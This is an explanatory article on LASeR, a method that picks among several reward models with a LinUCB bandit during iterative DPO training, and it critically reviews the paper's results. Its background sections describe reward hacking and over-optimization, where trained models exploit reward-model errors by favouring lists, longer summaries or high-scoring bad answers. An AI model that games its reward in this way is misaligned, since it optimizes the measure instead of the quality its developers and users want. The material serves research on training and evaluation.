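# LASeR: choosing among reward models with a multi-armed bandit

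## Before October 2024: training with one reward model or many

LASeR (Learning to Adaptively Select Rewards) is a method for training a language model with several reward models, which score answers as a stand-in for human judgement. A bandit algorithm, which learns by trial and error which of several options works best, picks the reward model for each batch of answers. Duy Nguyen, Archiki Prasad, Elias Stengel-Eskin and Mohit Bansal developed LASeR at the University of North Carolina (UNC) at Chapel Hill, where Stengel-Eskin was a postdoctoral researcher before moving to the University of Texas at Austin in 2025. They posted their paper, *LASeR* (2024), in October 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025.

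### One round of training on preferences

A reward model (RM) takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. Developers usually train it on human comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to one prompt and marks the better one, and the RM learns to give that answer the higher score. In the standard formulation, only the difference between two scores is meaningful. A difference of zero predicts an even split among annotators, a difference of one predicts that about 73% of them would choose the higher-scoring answer, and a difference of two predicts about 88%.

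In each round of iterative preference training, the policy model (the language model being trained) writes several answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. Suppose the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", used in an experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). One answer is "A sponge" and another is about a pipe that has trouble staying full. A small reward model in the experiment gave the sponge 0.23 and the pipe 0.03, so the two answers form a preference pair with the sponge marked as better. The policy model trains on this pair and many from other prompts, and the next round begins with new answers from the updated model. Nguyen and colleagues sample 30 answers to each prompt and draw ten pairs from them.

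The training step uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a loss that works on preference pairs without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. DPO trains the policy model to make the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the probabilities that the previous round's model gave them. Pairs that the policy model still ranks in the wrong order affect the update most. No person checks the pairs, so if the reward model ranks two answers wrongly, the policy model learns the wrong ranking.

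### The trouble with a single reward model

Nguyen and colleagues give three reasons against leaving all of this to one RM. The first is that an RM transfers poorly between tasks, because it reflects the comparisons it learned from and different tasks need different qualities. Creativity matters a great deal in a story, and correctness in a maths solution. The second is that public leaderboards don't reliably identify the best RM. Leaderboards such as RewardBench, which tests RMs on answer pairs with known preferences, depend on human labels, some of which are wrong or ambiguous.

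Even a leaderboard with perfect labels might miss differences between RMs. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained 25 RMs for each task and model size that differed only in their random seeds. On a summarization dataset, their 3-billion-parameter RMs averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, so a benchmark of that kind would have shown little difference between them. Yet two RMs with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 summaries was best. Some of those disagreements were presumably over near-equal summaries, but the RMs also scored each other's top choices markedly lower than their own.

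The remaining reason is over-optimization: training so hard against an RM that its score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues had measured this on models of the GPT-3 generation. Human labels in the necessary numbers would have cost too much, so they let a 6-billion-parameter RM play the part of the human and called its scores "gold". It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller "proxy" RMs. Then they sampled *n* answers to each prompt, kept the one with the highest proxy score, and watched the gold score of the winners as *n* grew. It rose at first and then fell, along the curve

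$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the selected answers have moved from what the original model would typically write, and α and β are constants fitted for each proxy RM. The gain αd dominates at first, but the loss βd² grows faster, so the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it still fit when they extended *n* to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, which delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall, with a loss of βd log *d* instead of βd².

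The riddle is an example of this decline. The winning answer was the sponge with ten samples (proxy 0.23, gold 0.48) and a tornado full of sharp debris with a hundred (proxy 0.90, gold −0.34). If those two answers had become a preference pair under that RM, the policy model would have learned to favour the tornado. However, single prompts are much noisier than the average, and on this one the gold score recovered at very large *n*, so the averaged curve is better evidence of the decline.

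None of these experiments used DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and related algorithms, which can train on a fixed set of pairs without an RM. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, followed the same curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still names the 2022 experiments as its closest empirical forerunner.

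One known remedy is to collect fresh human comparisons and retrain the RM between rounds. Under Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, splitting a distance *d* into *k* such rounds adds β*d* log *k* to the final gold score if the constants stay the same. Iterative preference training with ready-made RMs lacks this benefit because it generates new answers in every round but ranks them with an RM that hasn't been retrained.

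Even so, single RMs remained the norm. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, an ICLR 2026 paper, still describes most training pipelines as relying on one.

### Averaging several reward models

In 2023 and early 2024, the remedy researchers mostly pursued was the ensemble, which scores every answer with several RMs and combines the scores. If one RM overrates a bad answer, the others may not. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tried this in Gao and colleagues' setup, with a 7-billion-parameter gold RM and ensembles of five smaller RMs. The RMs in each ensemble shared their training data and differed only in random seed.

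The way one combines the scores can change which answer wins. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four RMs give a bad answer 0.2 and the fifth gives it 3.0, while all five give a decent answer 0.5. If one averages the scores, the bad answer gets 0.76 and wins. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score, so the bad answer gets 0.2 and loses. It also loses under uncertainty-weighted optimization if one subtracts half the variance from the mean, because its score falls to about 0.13.

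When Coste and colleagues picked the best of many samples, all three rules raised gold scores, by up to about 30% over the average for a single RM. The gain reached about 75% when they flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators. Only the two cautious rules avoided over-optimization with those noisy labels; plain averaging still led to it. Under PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, the cautious rules reduced over-optimization but prevented it only with a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single RM needed a penalty twenty times as large to prevent over-optimization, and this hurt performance.

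Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They used human preference data instead of labels from a gold RM, and compared ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onward with ensembles whose members differed only in the final fine-tuning. On summarization, the best of many samples, as chosen by the more diverse pretraining ensemble, beat the starting model's output 90% of the time, against 87.3% for the fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for an average single RM. The evaluator was a larger RM trained on the same data, which could inflate all of these numbers, but a separately prompted language model also favoured the ensembles. How the members' scores were combined made little difference, and plain averaging was usually the best method or close to it.

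Ensembles helped, but they did not end reward hacking, in which the policy model exploits errors in its RMs. After reinforcement learning against the diverse ensemble, about half of an assistant's answers were lists, compared with only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Every RM in the ensemble rewarded these habits, so a cautious rule had no disagreement to penalize. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy model's answers far from the RMs' training data, where the RMs all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The same limit applies to LASeR and any other method that draws on a pool of RMs, because no way of choosing among them will help if they all overrate lists.

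Nguyen and colleagues object to ensembles on two other grounds. The simpler one is the computation needed to run every model. RMs are usually large language models themselves, and for 30 answers to a prompt, an ensemble of four computes 120 scores where a single RM computes 30. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) had addressed this by giving one RM three output heads, which got about the same gold scores as three separate RMs. But the heads have to be trained on a shared model, so this method can't combine finished RMs from different developers.

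Their other objection is that the scores conflict. Averaging an RM that is good at maths with one that is bad at it can produce worse pairs than the good one alone, and an RM whose scores spread more widely will dominate the average. But conflict may not always be harmful. Uncertainty-weighted optimization uses disagreement as a sign that an answer may be exploiting an error in one of the RMs. I think the usefulness of disagreement depends mostly on which RMs are in the pool. When five RMs have the same training data and differ only by seed, disagreement is a reasonable sign of uncertainty, but among RMs with different training and strengths, it may only mean that one of them is bad at the task.

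### Choosing one at a time

Using a single RM for each batch avoids both problems. But without an ensemble, the chosen RM's errors go into the pairs unchecked, and the method needs a way to choose the RM. A multi-armed bandit is a standard way to learn this choice from experience. The name comes from slot machines: a gambler faces a row of machines (the arms) with unknown payouts, plays one at a time, and sees only what that machine pays. Playing the best machine so far earns money now, but trying the others may reveal a better one. A bandit algorithm balances the two to earn as much as possible overall.

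*A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) distinguishes versions of the bandit problem by what they assume about the payoffs. In the simplest version, each arm's average payoff is unknown but fixed. In a contextual bandit, it depends on information available before the choice, such as the prompt. An adversarial bandit does not assume that payoffs follow a stable pattern. This matters when the arms are ways of training a model, because what helps early in training may not help later.

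Bansal had used a bandit in this way four years before LASeR. *DORB* (Pasunuru, Guo and Bansal, 2020) trained models to write text by reinforcement learning, with automatic metrics as rewards. A model trained on one metric improved mostly on that metric, a problem much like over-optimization. The bandit's arms were the metrics. For writing a question that a given passage answers, there were three: word overlap with a human-written question (ROUGE-L), the estimated probability that the new question paraphrases the human one, and the probability that a question-answering model answers the new question correctly.

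Pasunuru and colleagues chose the arms with Exp3, an adversarial bandit algorithm. Exp3 keeps a weight for each arm, picks arms at random with probabilities based on the weights, and raises an arm's weight after a good payoff. The text model trained on the chosen metric for a number of steps. They then scored it on held-out validation examples with all three metrics and rescaled each score to between 0 and 1 based on that metric's recent history. The average of the rescaled scores was the bandit reward, the payoff for choosing an arm, which is separate from the metric scores that train the text model. A second version added a controller that identified the lagging metric and switched to a bandit dedicated to improving it.

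Human raters scored the resulting questions for relevance on a five-point scale. The single bandit scored 4.56, compared with 4.40 for a model that alternated between the metrics on a fixed schedule and 4.28 for one trained on ROUGE-L alone. Both differences were statistically significant, while coherence hardly changed. On the automatic measures, choosing metrics at random did about as well as the fixed schedule and slightly worse than the bandit, which suggests that learning which metric to use helped more than just varying the metrics. But the margins were small. On BLEU-4, another overlap measure, the bandit scored 18.68 and random choice 18.31.

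DORB's bandit had good information to learn from, because two of its three metrics compared the output with a human-written question and the third relied on a known answer. A policy model that answers open-ended requests has no such reference. Human ratings after every batch would be far too slow and expensive. The RMs' own scores can't show which RM to use, because one that overrates bad answers could look like the best choice. The bandit therefore needs another signal to learn from.

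## October 2024: how LASeR picks a reward model

After the policy model trains on pairs that an RM has ranked, LASeR uses the negative of the training loss as the bandit's reward for choosing that RM. The reward is therefore higher when the policy model fits the RM's rankings better. LASeR doesn't need validation scores, which DORB used to guide its bandit.

### One training step

Each step starts with a batch of 16 prompts. The policy model computes a vector for every token (a word or piece of a word) in each prompt. LASeR keeps the last token's vector, a list of 4,096 numbers that can carry information about the whole prompt because the model computes it from all the earlier tokens. LASeR then averages the 16 vectors to get the context, the only information about the batch that the bandit uses to pick one of four RMs.

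The policy model then writes 30 answers to each prompt, the chosen RM scores all 480, and LASeR uses the scores to form ten random pairs per prompt. The policy model trains on these 160 pairs, and the resulting loss updates the bandit's estimate for the chosen RM, leaving the other three estimates unchanged. LASeR runs for ten iterations, each of which is one pass through the training prompts. On GSM8K, a dataset of school maths problems with 6,750 training questions, the bandit makes about 420 choices per iteration.

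In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, LASeR selects one reward model for each batch, although they often write that it selects one for each "instance". They also tried batches of one, so that LASeR selected a reward model for each prompt, and found similar performance but much slower training.

A single RM may suit a batch badly if the prompts in it differ widely. On WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots, Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by filling each batch from one category: creative writing, analysis, coding, factual questions or maths. A small ready-made classifier assigns the categories. The bandit isn't given the category label, but it probably benefits from the sorting, since the average vector of 16 coding prompts should be easy to tell from that of 16 story prompts, while averaging a mixed batch would blur the difference. Nguyen and colleagues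 shuffle the batches for the reasoning datasets, which have no such categories.

### The training loss

For one preference pair, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \log\frac{\pi_m(y^w \mid x)}{\pi_{m-1}(y^w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_m(y^l \mid x)}{\pi_{m-1}(y^l \mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^w$ the preferred answer and $y^l$ the rejected one. $\pi_m(y \mid x)$ is the policy model's probability of answer $y$ in the current iteration $m$, and $\pi_{m-1}$ is the model from the previous iteration, kept fixed as a reference. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that sets how sharply the loss responds to Δ.

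The margin Δ measures how far training has moved the policy model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one since the last iteration. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.693, when βΔ is 0. It falls to 0.313 when βΔ is 1 and rises to 1.313 when βΔ is −1.

DPO depends only on the difference between the two answers, so the loss can fall even while both become less probable. For reasoning tasks, Nguyen and colleagues therefore add a negative log-likelihood (NLL) term that pushes up the probability of the preferred answer:

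$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} = -\frac{\log \pi_m(y^w \mid x)}{|y^w|},$$

where $|y^w|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. The total loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the sum of the two terms for reasoning tasks and the DPO term alone for WildChat, averaged over all pairs in the batch.

### From loss to bandit reward

Losses differ between tasks and drift during training, so LASeR rescales them before the bandit uses them. It takes the negative loss of every earlier batch and finds the 20th and 80th percentiles of these values, $q_{\text{lo}}$ and $q_{\text{hi}}$. The bandit reward for a new batch is

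$$r = \frac{-\mathcal{L} - q_{\text{lo}}}{q_{\text{hi}} - q_{\text{lo}}},$$

with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. Suppose the percentiles are −0.70 and −0.60. A loss of 0.66 then earns (−0.66 + 0.70)/0.10 = 0.4, while any loss above 0.70 earns nothing and any loss below 0.60 earns the full 1.

The first version of the paper defined this reward without explaining why a low loss should identify a good RM. Nguyen and colleagues added an explanation in the July 2025 revision. They argue that a lower DPO loss goes with a larger gap between the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected answers, which indicates that the RM's feedback helped the policy model sharpen its rankings. An RM with informative and consistent rankings should therefore receive a higher reward than one with uninformative rankings. They add that the policy model can already distinguish good answers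 from bad ones to some extent. When they tested Llama-3-8B on answer pairs from RewardBench, it gave the better answer a slightly higher log-probability in most cases, though the differences clustered around zero.

The DPO term measures each answer against the previous iteration's model, so that existing ability doesn't enter it directly. When an iteration begins, the current model is identical to the previous one, so the margin is zero and the loss is ln 2 on every pair, whichever RM labelled it and whether or not the label is right. The loss falls only as the policy model moves towards the labels, so the DPO term reflects how readily the policy model learns an RM's labels.

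This reward does penalize noise. Suppose an RM labels pairs by coin flip, and training has moved βΔ to 1 on half of its new pairs and to −1 on the other half. The average loss is then 0.813, which is worse than with no training. An RM with consistent labels, for which βΔ is 1 on every pair, would get 0.313. But an RM whose labels are consistently wrong could also get 0.313, and *Reward Model Routing in Alignment*, which adopts this reward, acknowledges that the reward might favour RMs that agree with a flawed policy model.

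An RM can also get credit for improvements that came from training on other RMs' labels, because the loss on a batch depends on every update since the iteration began. If those updates make the loss drift down during each iteration, an RM chosen late will get a higher bandit reward than an equally good one chosen early. Rescaling against the whole history doesn't remove this advantage, because it recurs in every iteration.

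The NLL term, by contrast, has no reference model, so it is low from the start if the RM prefers answers that the policy model already finds probable. If the tokens of one RM's preferred answers have a typical probability of 90%, the term is 0.105, and at 80% it is 0.223. With the percentiles in the example above, that difference alone could move the bandit reward from 0 to 1. On reasoning tasks, then, an RM can get a higher bandit reward just because its preferences match the policy model's, before any learning.

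### Choosing an RM with LinUCB

DORB's Exp3 ignored what the inputs were about. LASeR uses LinUCB, which Lihong Li and colleagues introduced in 2010 for recommending news articles, and which predicts each arm's payoff from the context. For every batch it computes an index for each RM *k* and picks the RM with the highest:

$$\text{index}_k = c^\top\hat\theta_k + \alpha\sqrt{c^\top A_k^{-1} c}, \qquad \hat\theta_k = A_k^{-1} b_k.$$

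The vector *c* is the context. The first term is the predicted bandit reward, a weighted sum of the numbers in *c* with weights $\hat\theta_k$ that LinUCB learns separately for each RM. The second term is an uncertainty bonus, scaled by α, that is large when the RM has scored few batches like this one.

LinUCB keeps two records for each RM. The matrix $A_k$, with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, accumulates the contexts in which the RM was chosen, and the vector $b_k$ accumulates the same contexts multiplied by the rewards that followed. After a batch with context *c* and bandit reward *r*, the chosen RM's records change to

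$$A_k \leftarrow A_k + cc^\top, \qquad b_k \leftarrow b_k + r\,c.$$

$A_k$ starts as the identity matrix and $b_k$ starts with random values, so the first choices are partly arbitrary.

Nguyen and colleagues chose LinUCB because it uses the context and needs little computation. Inverting the four matrices takes 1.27 seconds per batch, while one forward and backward pass of the policy model takes 36.39 seconds. Their figure of 1.6 million learnable parameters for the bandit, including the matrices, can't be right for vectors of 4,096 numbers, because one such matrix has 16.8 million entries and four have 67 million. The reported total would fit vectors of about 630 numbers, or it may come from a misplaced decimal point in the count for a single matrix. Even 67 million parameters is very small compared with an RM with 7 billion.

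### A toy example

An invented example with two RMs shows how the index works. The context is the single number 1 for every batch. Both RMs start with A = 1 and b = 0, and the bonus weight is 1. Each index is then 0 + 1 = 1.0, and we break the tie in favour of RM1.

The policy model trains on RM1's pairs and ends with a loss of 0.66, which gives a reward of 0.4 with the percentiles used earlier. RM1 now has A = 2 and b = 0.4, so its predicted reward is 0.4/2 = 0.2, its bonus is √(1/2) ≈ 0.707, and its index falls to 0.907. RM2's index is still 1.0, so the bandit tries RM2 next. RM2 gets a reward of 0.9, which raises its index to 0.45 + 0.707 = 1.157, and the bandit keeps using it. If RM2 kept getting 0.9, the bandit wouldn't return to RM1 for about 19,500 batches, even if RM1's low first reward was due to chance.

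With a bonus weight of 0.5, both indices start at 0.5. If the bandit picks RM1 first and RM1 earns 0.8 on every batch, its index is 0.4 + 0.354 = 0.754 after one batch and stays above 0.5, because the predicted reward rises towards 0.8 as the bonus shrinks. The bandit therefore never picks RM2, even if RM2 would have earned 1.0 on every batch. With a bonus weight of 1 and the same rewards, RM1's index would drop below RM2's index of 1.0 after 16 batches, and the bandit would pick RM2.

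So the bonus weight can determine whether the bandit ever discovers a better RM, and the paper gives no value for it. The length of the context vector *c* also matters. If *c* has length 10 instead of 1, an untried RM gets a bonus of 10α, and one batch with that context cuts the bonus to just under α. A low bonus weight might then do no harm, since untried RMs would still have a large advantage. Nguyen and colleagues don't report the typical length of their context vectors or the spread of the random starting values, so it is hard to tell how much their bandit explores. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* reports that LinUCB often settled on a single RM within a few batches.

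### The four reward models

The pool consists of four models with about 7 billion parameters each, which Nguyen and colleagues took from RewardBench:

- Zephyr-7B-Alpha, a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned with DPO on the datasets UltraChat and UltraFeedback.
- Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, which its developers fine-tuned on example answers and then with DPO.
- Eurus-7B-KTO, fine-tuned on UltraInteract and UltraFeedback with KTO, another loss for learning from preferences.
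- OLMo-7B-Instruct, the instruction-following version of OLMo-7B, also fine-tuned on UltraFeedback.

Three of the four learned from UltraFeedback, so they may share some errors.

All four are chat models, and none has an output that gives a score, so LASeR scores an answer by its log-likelihood, $\log \pi_R(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_R$ is the chat model serving as the RM. This is the logarithm of the probability that the model would write exactly the answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. The RM doesn't need to generate any text, since one pass over the finished answer gives the probability of every token.

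In the theory behind DPO, the natural score for an answer is its log-likelihood under the DPO-trained model minus its log-likelihood under the reference model from before DPO training. The subtraction removes much of the effect of things unrelated to preferences, such as common phrasing. LASeR leaves out the reference model, which saves computation, but its scores then reflect how predictable an answer is as well as how preferred it is.

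The scores also depend on length, because the log-likelihood of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. None of these can be above zero, so extra tokens never raise the total. If every token has a probability of 90%, an answer of 50 tokens scores −5.3 and one of 100 tokens scores −10.5. Nguyen and colleagues say that the scores need no normalization because LASeR only uses them to rank answers. This holds for differences of scale between RMs, since LASeR never compares one RM's scores with another's, but not for differences in length, since the same RM has to rank short answers against long ones. As written, the formula favours short answers, the opposite of the bias in Eisenstein and colleagues' summaries. This may matter little on a maths problem, where a short solution may be as good as a long one, but answers to a request for a detailed analysis could suffer.

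Scoring by likelihood also ties the RMs more closely to the bandit reward. An RM that assigns probabilities much like the policy model's will tend to prefer answers that are probable under the policy model, which lowers the NLL term on reasoning tasks. Nguyen and colleagues warn of a related risk, that the bandit could spuriously favour an RM that comes from the same underlying model as the policy model. Some of their experiments come close to this. They train a Mistral-7B policy model with a pool that includes Zephyr, a fine-tuned Mistral-7B. They also train a Qwen2.5-32B policy model with a pool that includes an RM derived from Qwen2.5-32B. Their main experiments use Llama-3-8B, which is not the base of any RM in the pool.

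### Selecting answers without training

Training on long documents takes a lot of compute, so for tasks such as answering questions about an article, Nguyen and colleagues leave the policy model unchanged and use LASeR only to select answers. They use best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one the RM scores highest. The bandit is first trained on a set of training prompts. For these, it picks an RM, the RM picks an answer, and the negative NLL loss, rescaled as before, is the bandit reward. The trained bandit then chooses the RM for the test prompts.

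The paper doesn't specify which answer's likelihood goes into this loss, but it is presumably the answer the RM selected. If the loss used fixed reference answers, a model that doesn't change would have the same loss whichever RM the bandit picked, so the bandit could learn nothing about the RMs from it.

If so, the reward means something different here than in training. The policy model isn't updated, so the reward can't show whether an RM's feedback improved it. An RM gets a higher reward when it selects answers to which the policy model already assigns a high average log-probability per token. Ranking all *n* answers by their likelihood under the policy model would find such answers without an RM, but Nguyen and colleagues don't include this baseline.

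## October 2024 to October 2025: the gains the authors report

Nguyen and colleagues posted their paper on 2 October 2024 and revised it on 9 July 2025. The abstract of their NeurIPS poster has the same headline figures as the July revision. LASeR's scores hardly changed between the two versions of the paper, but the revision compares it with more methods.

The first version had five baselines. Best RM trains only with Zephyr, the pool's top model on RewardBench, and a second baseline is the average result of training with each of the four RMs alone. Random selection draws an RM by lot for every batch, sequential selection goes through the RMs in a fixed order, and the score ensemble averages the scores of all four. The July revision added three more:

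- Classifier selection uses a small neural network to pick an RM for each prompt. The network learned from RewardBench's 2,985 examples which RM separates the good answer from the bad one most clearly.
- The agreement ensemble draws 100 pairs from 32 answers to each prompt and keeps the ten on whose ranking the RMs agree most.
- The online ensemble averages the RMs' scores with weights that it updates after every batch.

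The figures in the abstract changed too. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the first abstract gave LASeR's win rate as 71.45% against sequential selection, and the revised one gives 72.69% against the score ensemble. The higher figure comes from the change of baseline, since the revision still reports 71.45% against sequential selection. For long documents, the first abstract gave gains over random selection, including 2.42 points for Llama-3-8B on questions about several documents. The results table of Nguyen and colleagues lists that gain for Mistral-7B and a gain of 1.75 points for Llama-3-8B. The revised abstract compares LASeR with the score ensemble throughout.

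### Reasoning

Nguyen and colleagues trained and tested Llama-3-8B on three reasoning datasets. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that require several unstated steps of commonsense reasoning, GSM8K has school maths problems, and MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects. The table gives the average accuracy over the three datasets, from the July revision. "Fine-tuning only" is Llama-3-8B trained on human-written answers, without preference training.

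| Method | Average accuracy (%) | LASeR's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| LASeR | 76.32 | – |
| Agreement ensemble | 75.41 | 0.91 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat alone | 75.13 | 1.19 |
| Best RM (Zephyr alone) | 74.87 | 1.45 |
| Random selection | 74.74 | 1.58 |
| Score ensemble | 73.65 | 2.67 |
| Fine-tuning only | 71.83 | 4.49 |

The 2.67-point gain in the abstract is LASeR's lead over the score ensemble, a weak baseline here. Training with each RM alone gives 73.62% on average, so averaging the four scores was no better than picking one RM at random. One reason may be that the RM with the most widely spread scores dominates the average. The agreement ensemble, which uses only the rankings, did 1.76 points better than the score ensemble. Before the revision added the agreement ensemble, the strongest multi-RM baseline was sequential selection, which LASeR led by 1.37 points.

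Results varied a good deal with the choice of a single RM. Training with OLMo alone gave 71.62%, slightly worse than no preference training, and Eurus gave 72.84%. But a user who chose the RM by its RewardBench ranking would have picked Zephyr, which came within 0.26 points of Qwen, the best choice in hindsight. On these datasets, choosing by the leaderboard therefore worked better than one would expect from the case against single RMs.

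LASeR's 1.19-point lead over Qwen is more interesting than the headline gain because choosing the best RM for each dataset would explain almost none of it. Qwen was the best single RM on StrategyQA and MMLU, and Zephyr was the best on GSM8K. A bandit that used only the best RM for each dataset would average about 75.16%. If the remaining 1.16 points are real, they come from using several RMs on the same dataset. The random selection result is some evidence for this. It beat the average single RM by 1.12 points, although it also trained for 25 iterations instead of ten. Classifier selection, at 74.60%, did no better than random selection.

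All of these figures come from single training runs. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the reasoning experiments with five random seeds for LASeR and the two baselines they considered the most competitive:

| Method | StrategyQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASeR | 85.87 ± 0.11 | 74.95 ± 0.27 | 68.32 ± 0.26 |
| Agreement ensemble | 84.05 ± 0.26 | 73.65 ± 0.42 | 68.07 ± 0.44 |
| Best RM | 84.26 ± 0.09 | 73.10 ± 0.22 | 67.11 ± 0.13 |

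The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations. On GSM8K, LASeR leads the agreement ensemble by 1.30 points, several times the spread between seeds, and it also leads clearly on StrategyQA. On MMLU its lead is 0.25 points, which is within the spread, and the agreement ensemble was slightly ahead in the single run. LASeR's average five-seed lead across the datasets is about 1.1 points over the agreement ensemble and 1.6 over Best RM, so the single runs didn't overstate the lead.

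However, the spread across seeds reflects only randomness in training, because every run uses the same test questions. StrategyQA's test set has 556 questions, so LASeR's lead over Best RM there is about nine questions, and a different set of 556 might well change it. Each question counts for 0.18 points, so the reported spread for Best RM over five runs is about half a question, which is surprisingly small.

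The gains partly carried over to datasets that the policy model had not trained on. After training on StrategyQA and MMLU, the LASeR model scored 69.26% on CommonsenseQA, another commonsense test, against 67.59% for Best RM and 68.31% for random selection. After training on GSM8K, it scored 31.67% on the harder MATH dataset, against 31.54% for Best RM, so almost none of its lead on GSM8K carried over.

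LASeR stayed ahead of sequential selection when the training loss changed. It led by 2.4 points on average with the NLL term alone and by 1.7 with DPO alone. With KTO, a loss that doesn't need preference pairs, the lead was less than a point.

### Open-ended requests

WildChat's prompts have no answer key, so Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model, pick the better of two models' answers to each prompt. They compared the model trained with LASeR against copies of Llama-3-8B trained on the same prompts in other ways. Language-model judges tend to favour longer answers, so the evaluation method, length-controlled AlpacaEval, corrects the win rate for length. A win rate of 50% would mean that the two models are equally good.

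| Opponent's training | LASeR's win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Zephyr alone (Best RM) | 56.34 |
| Eurus alone | 59.02 |
| Qwen alone | 63.47 |
| OLMo alone | 66.72 |
| Online ensemble | 67.88 |
| Sequential selection | 71.45 |
| Score ensemble | 72.69 |
| Random selection | 78.33 |

LASeR beat all of them, but the headline figure is again its lead over a weak baseline. Its lead is much smaller over Best RM, which is what a user would get by taking the top model from the leaderboard. If the judge compared answers to all 5,000 prompts in WildChat's test set, chance in the choice of prompts would move a win rate by only about 0.7 points, so 56.34% would be clearly above half. The WildChat experiment was not repeated with other seeds, and no human judged the answers.

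The order of the opponents is odd, because each of the four RMs alone produced a stronger opponent than any of the listed ways of mixing them. Random selection did much worse here than OLMo, the worst single RM. One would expect a random mixture to fall between its best and worst RMs, as it did on the reasoning datasets, where it nearly matched Best RM. If the judge's choices follow a single scale of quality, the two win rates imply that the OLMo-trained model would beat the one trained with random selection about 64% of the time.

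Nguyen and colleagues attribute the mixtures' poor results to conflict between the RMs. To measure this conflict, they had the RMs rank pairs of answers from Llama-3-8B, then calculated F1 scores for one RM's rankings by treating another's as correct. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and two RMs that ranked balanced pairs at random would score about 0.5. On MMLU, Qwen and Zephyr scored 0.77, Qwen and Eurus 0.58, and Qwen and OLMo 0.43, which is no more agreement than chance would produce, and perhaps less. The RMs disagreed more on WildChat, which has a wider range of prompts.

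Conflict between RMs plausibly explains the score ensemble's weakness, since averaging two opposed rankings yields pairs that neither RM would have chosen. It could also hurt random selection, because coding prompts might train the policy model towards Qwen's preferences in one batch and OLMo's in the next, undoing some of the learning. LASeR also switches between RMs, so it avoids this problem only if it assigns them to prompts fairly consistently.

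But conflict between the RMs can't be the whole explanation, because some of them also agreed only at chance level on MMLU, where random selection scored 67.85% and Best RM 67.15%. Over-optimization is another possible explanation. Random and sequential selection trained for 25 iterations, compared with ten for the other methods, which gave the policy models more time to exploit errors in the RMs. The paper has no experiment that separates these explanations, such as stopping random selection after ten iterations. It also doesn't compare random selection on WildChat with the model from before preference training, so it is unclear whether random selection improved the model slightly or made it worse.

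Nguyen and colleagues also tried a more varied pool, with the best 7-billion-parameter RM from each of RewardBench's four categories. Tulu-2-DPO-7B and MMPO-Gemma-7B replaced Eurus and OLMo, the two weakest members of the earlier pool. LASeR's win rate was 56.28% against the best RM in the new pool and 57.21% against the agreement ensemble. Its lead over a good single RM stayed about the same as with the earlier pool.

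### Long documents

On LongBench, a collection of tasks with long inputs, LASeR only selects answers. Question answering and few-shot tasks (whose prompts include worked examples) are again scored with F1, but here F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference answer. Summaries are scored with ROUGE-L, the overlap measure that DORB also used.

With Llama-3-8B, LASeR scored 37.47 on questions about a single document, 2.96 points more than the score ensemble and 2.35 more than Best RM. On few-shot tasks it scored 73.31, 2.97 points more than the score ensemble and 1.52 more than Best RM. The score ensemble was again a weak baseline. Its few-shot score works out to 70.34, only 0.11 points above what Llama-3-8B gets without any RM. On questions about several documents, LASeR beat Best RM by 1.11 points. On summarization it scored 34.13, slightly below Best RM's 34.26.

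With Mistral-7B, even these gains over Best RM disappear. LASeR was ahead by 0.21 points on single-document questions and 0.13 on few-shot tasks, but behind by 0.13 on multi-document questions and 0.34 on summarization. Nguyen and colleagues write that LASeR has the highest multi-document score with this model, but their table lists 27.80 for LASeR and 27.93 for Best RM. Always using Zephyr would have worked just as well for Mistral-7B without a bandit.

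### Training time

Nguyen and colleagues timed each method's training on GSM8K using the same hardware. The score ensemble took about twice as long as LASeR, and sequential selection took about three times as long.

The two savings have different causes. The score ensemble ran for ten iterations, like LASeR, but used four RMs at once. LASeR's saving over the ensemble should hold wherever scoring takes up much of the training time, and it would probably grow with the number of RMs. Sequential selection also uses one RM at a time, so each iteration should take about as long as one of LASeR's. It took longer overall mainly because it ran for 25 iterations. Nguyen and colleagues stopped each method when its performance on held-out development questions stopped changing much, so the threefold speedup depends on that stopping rule.

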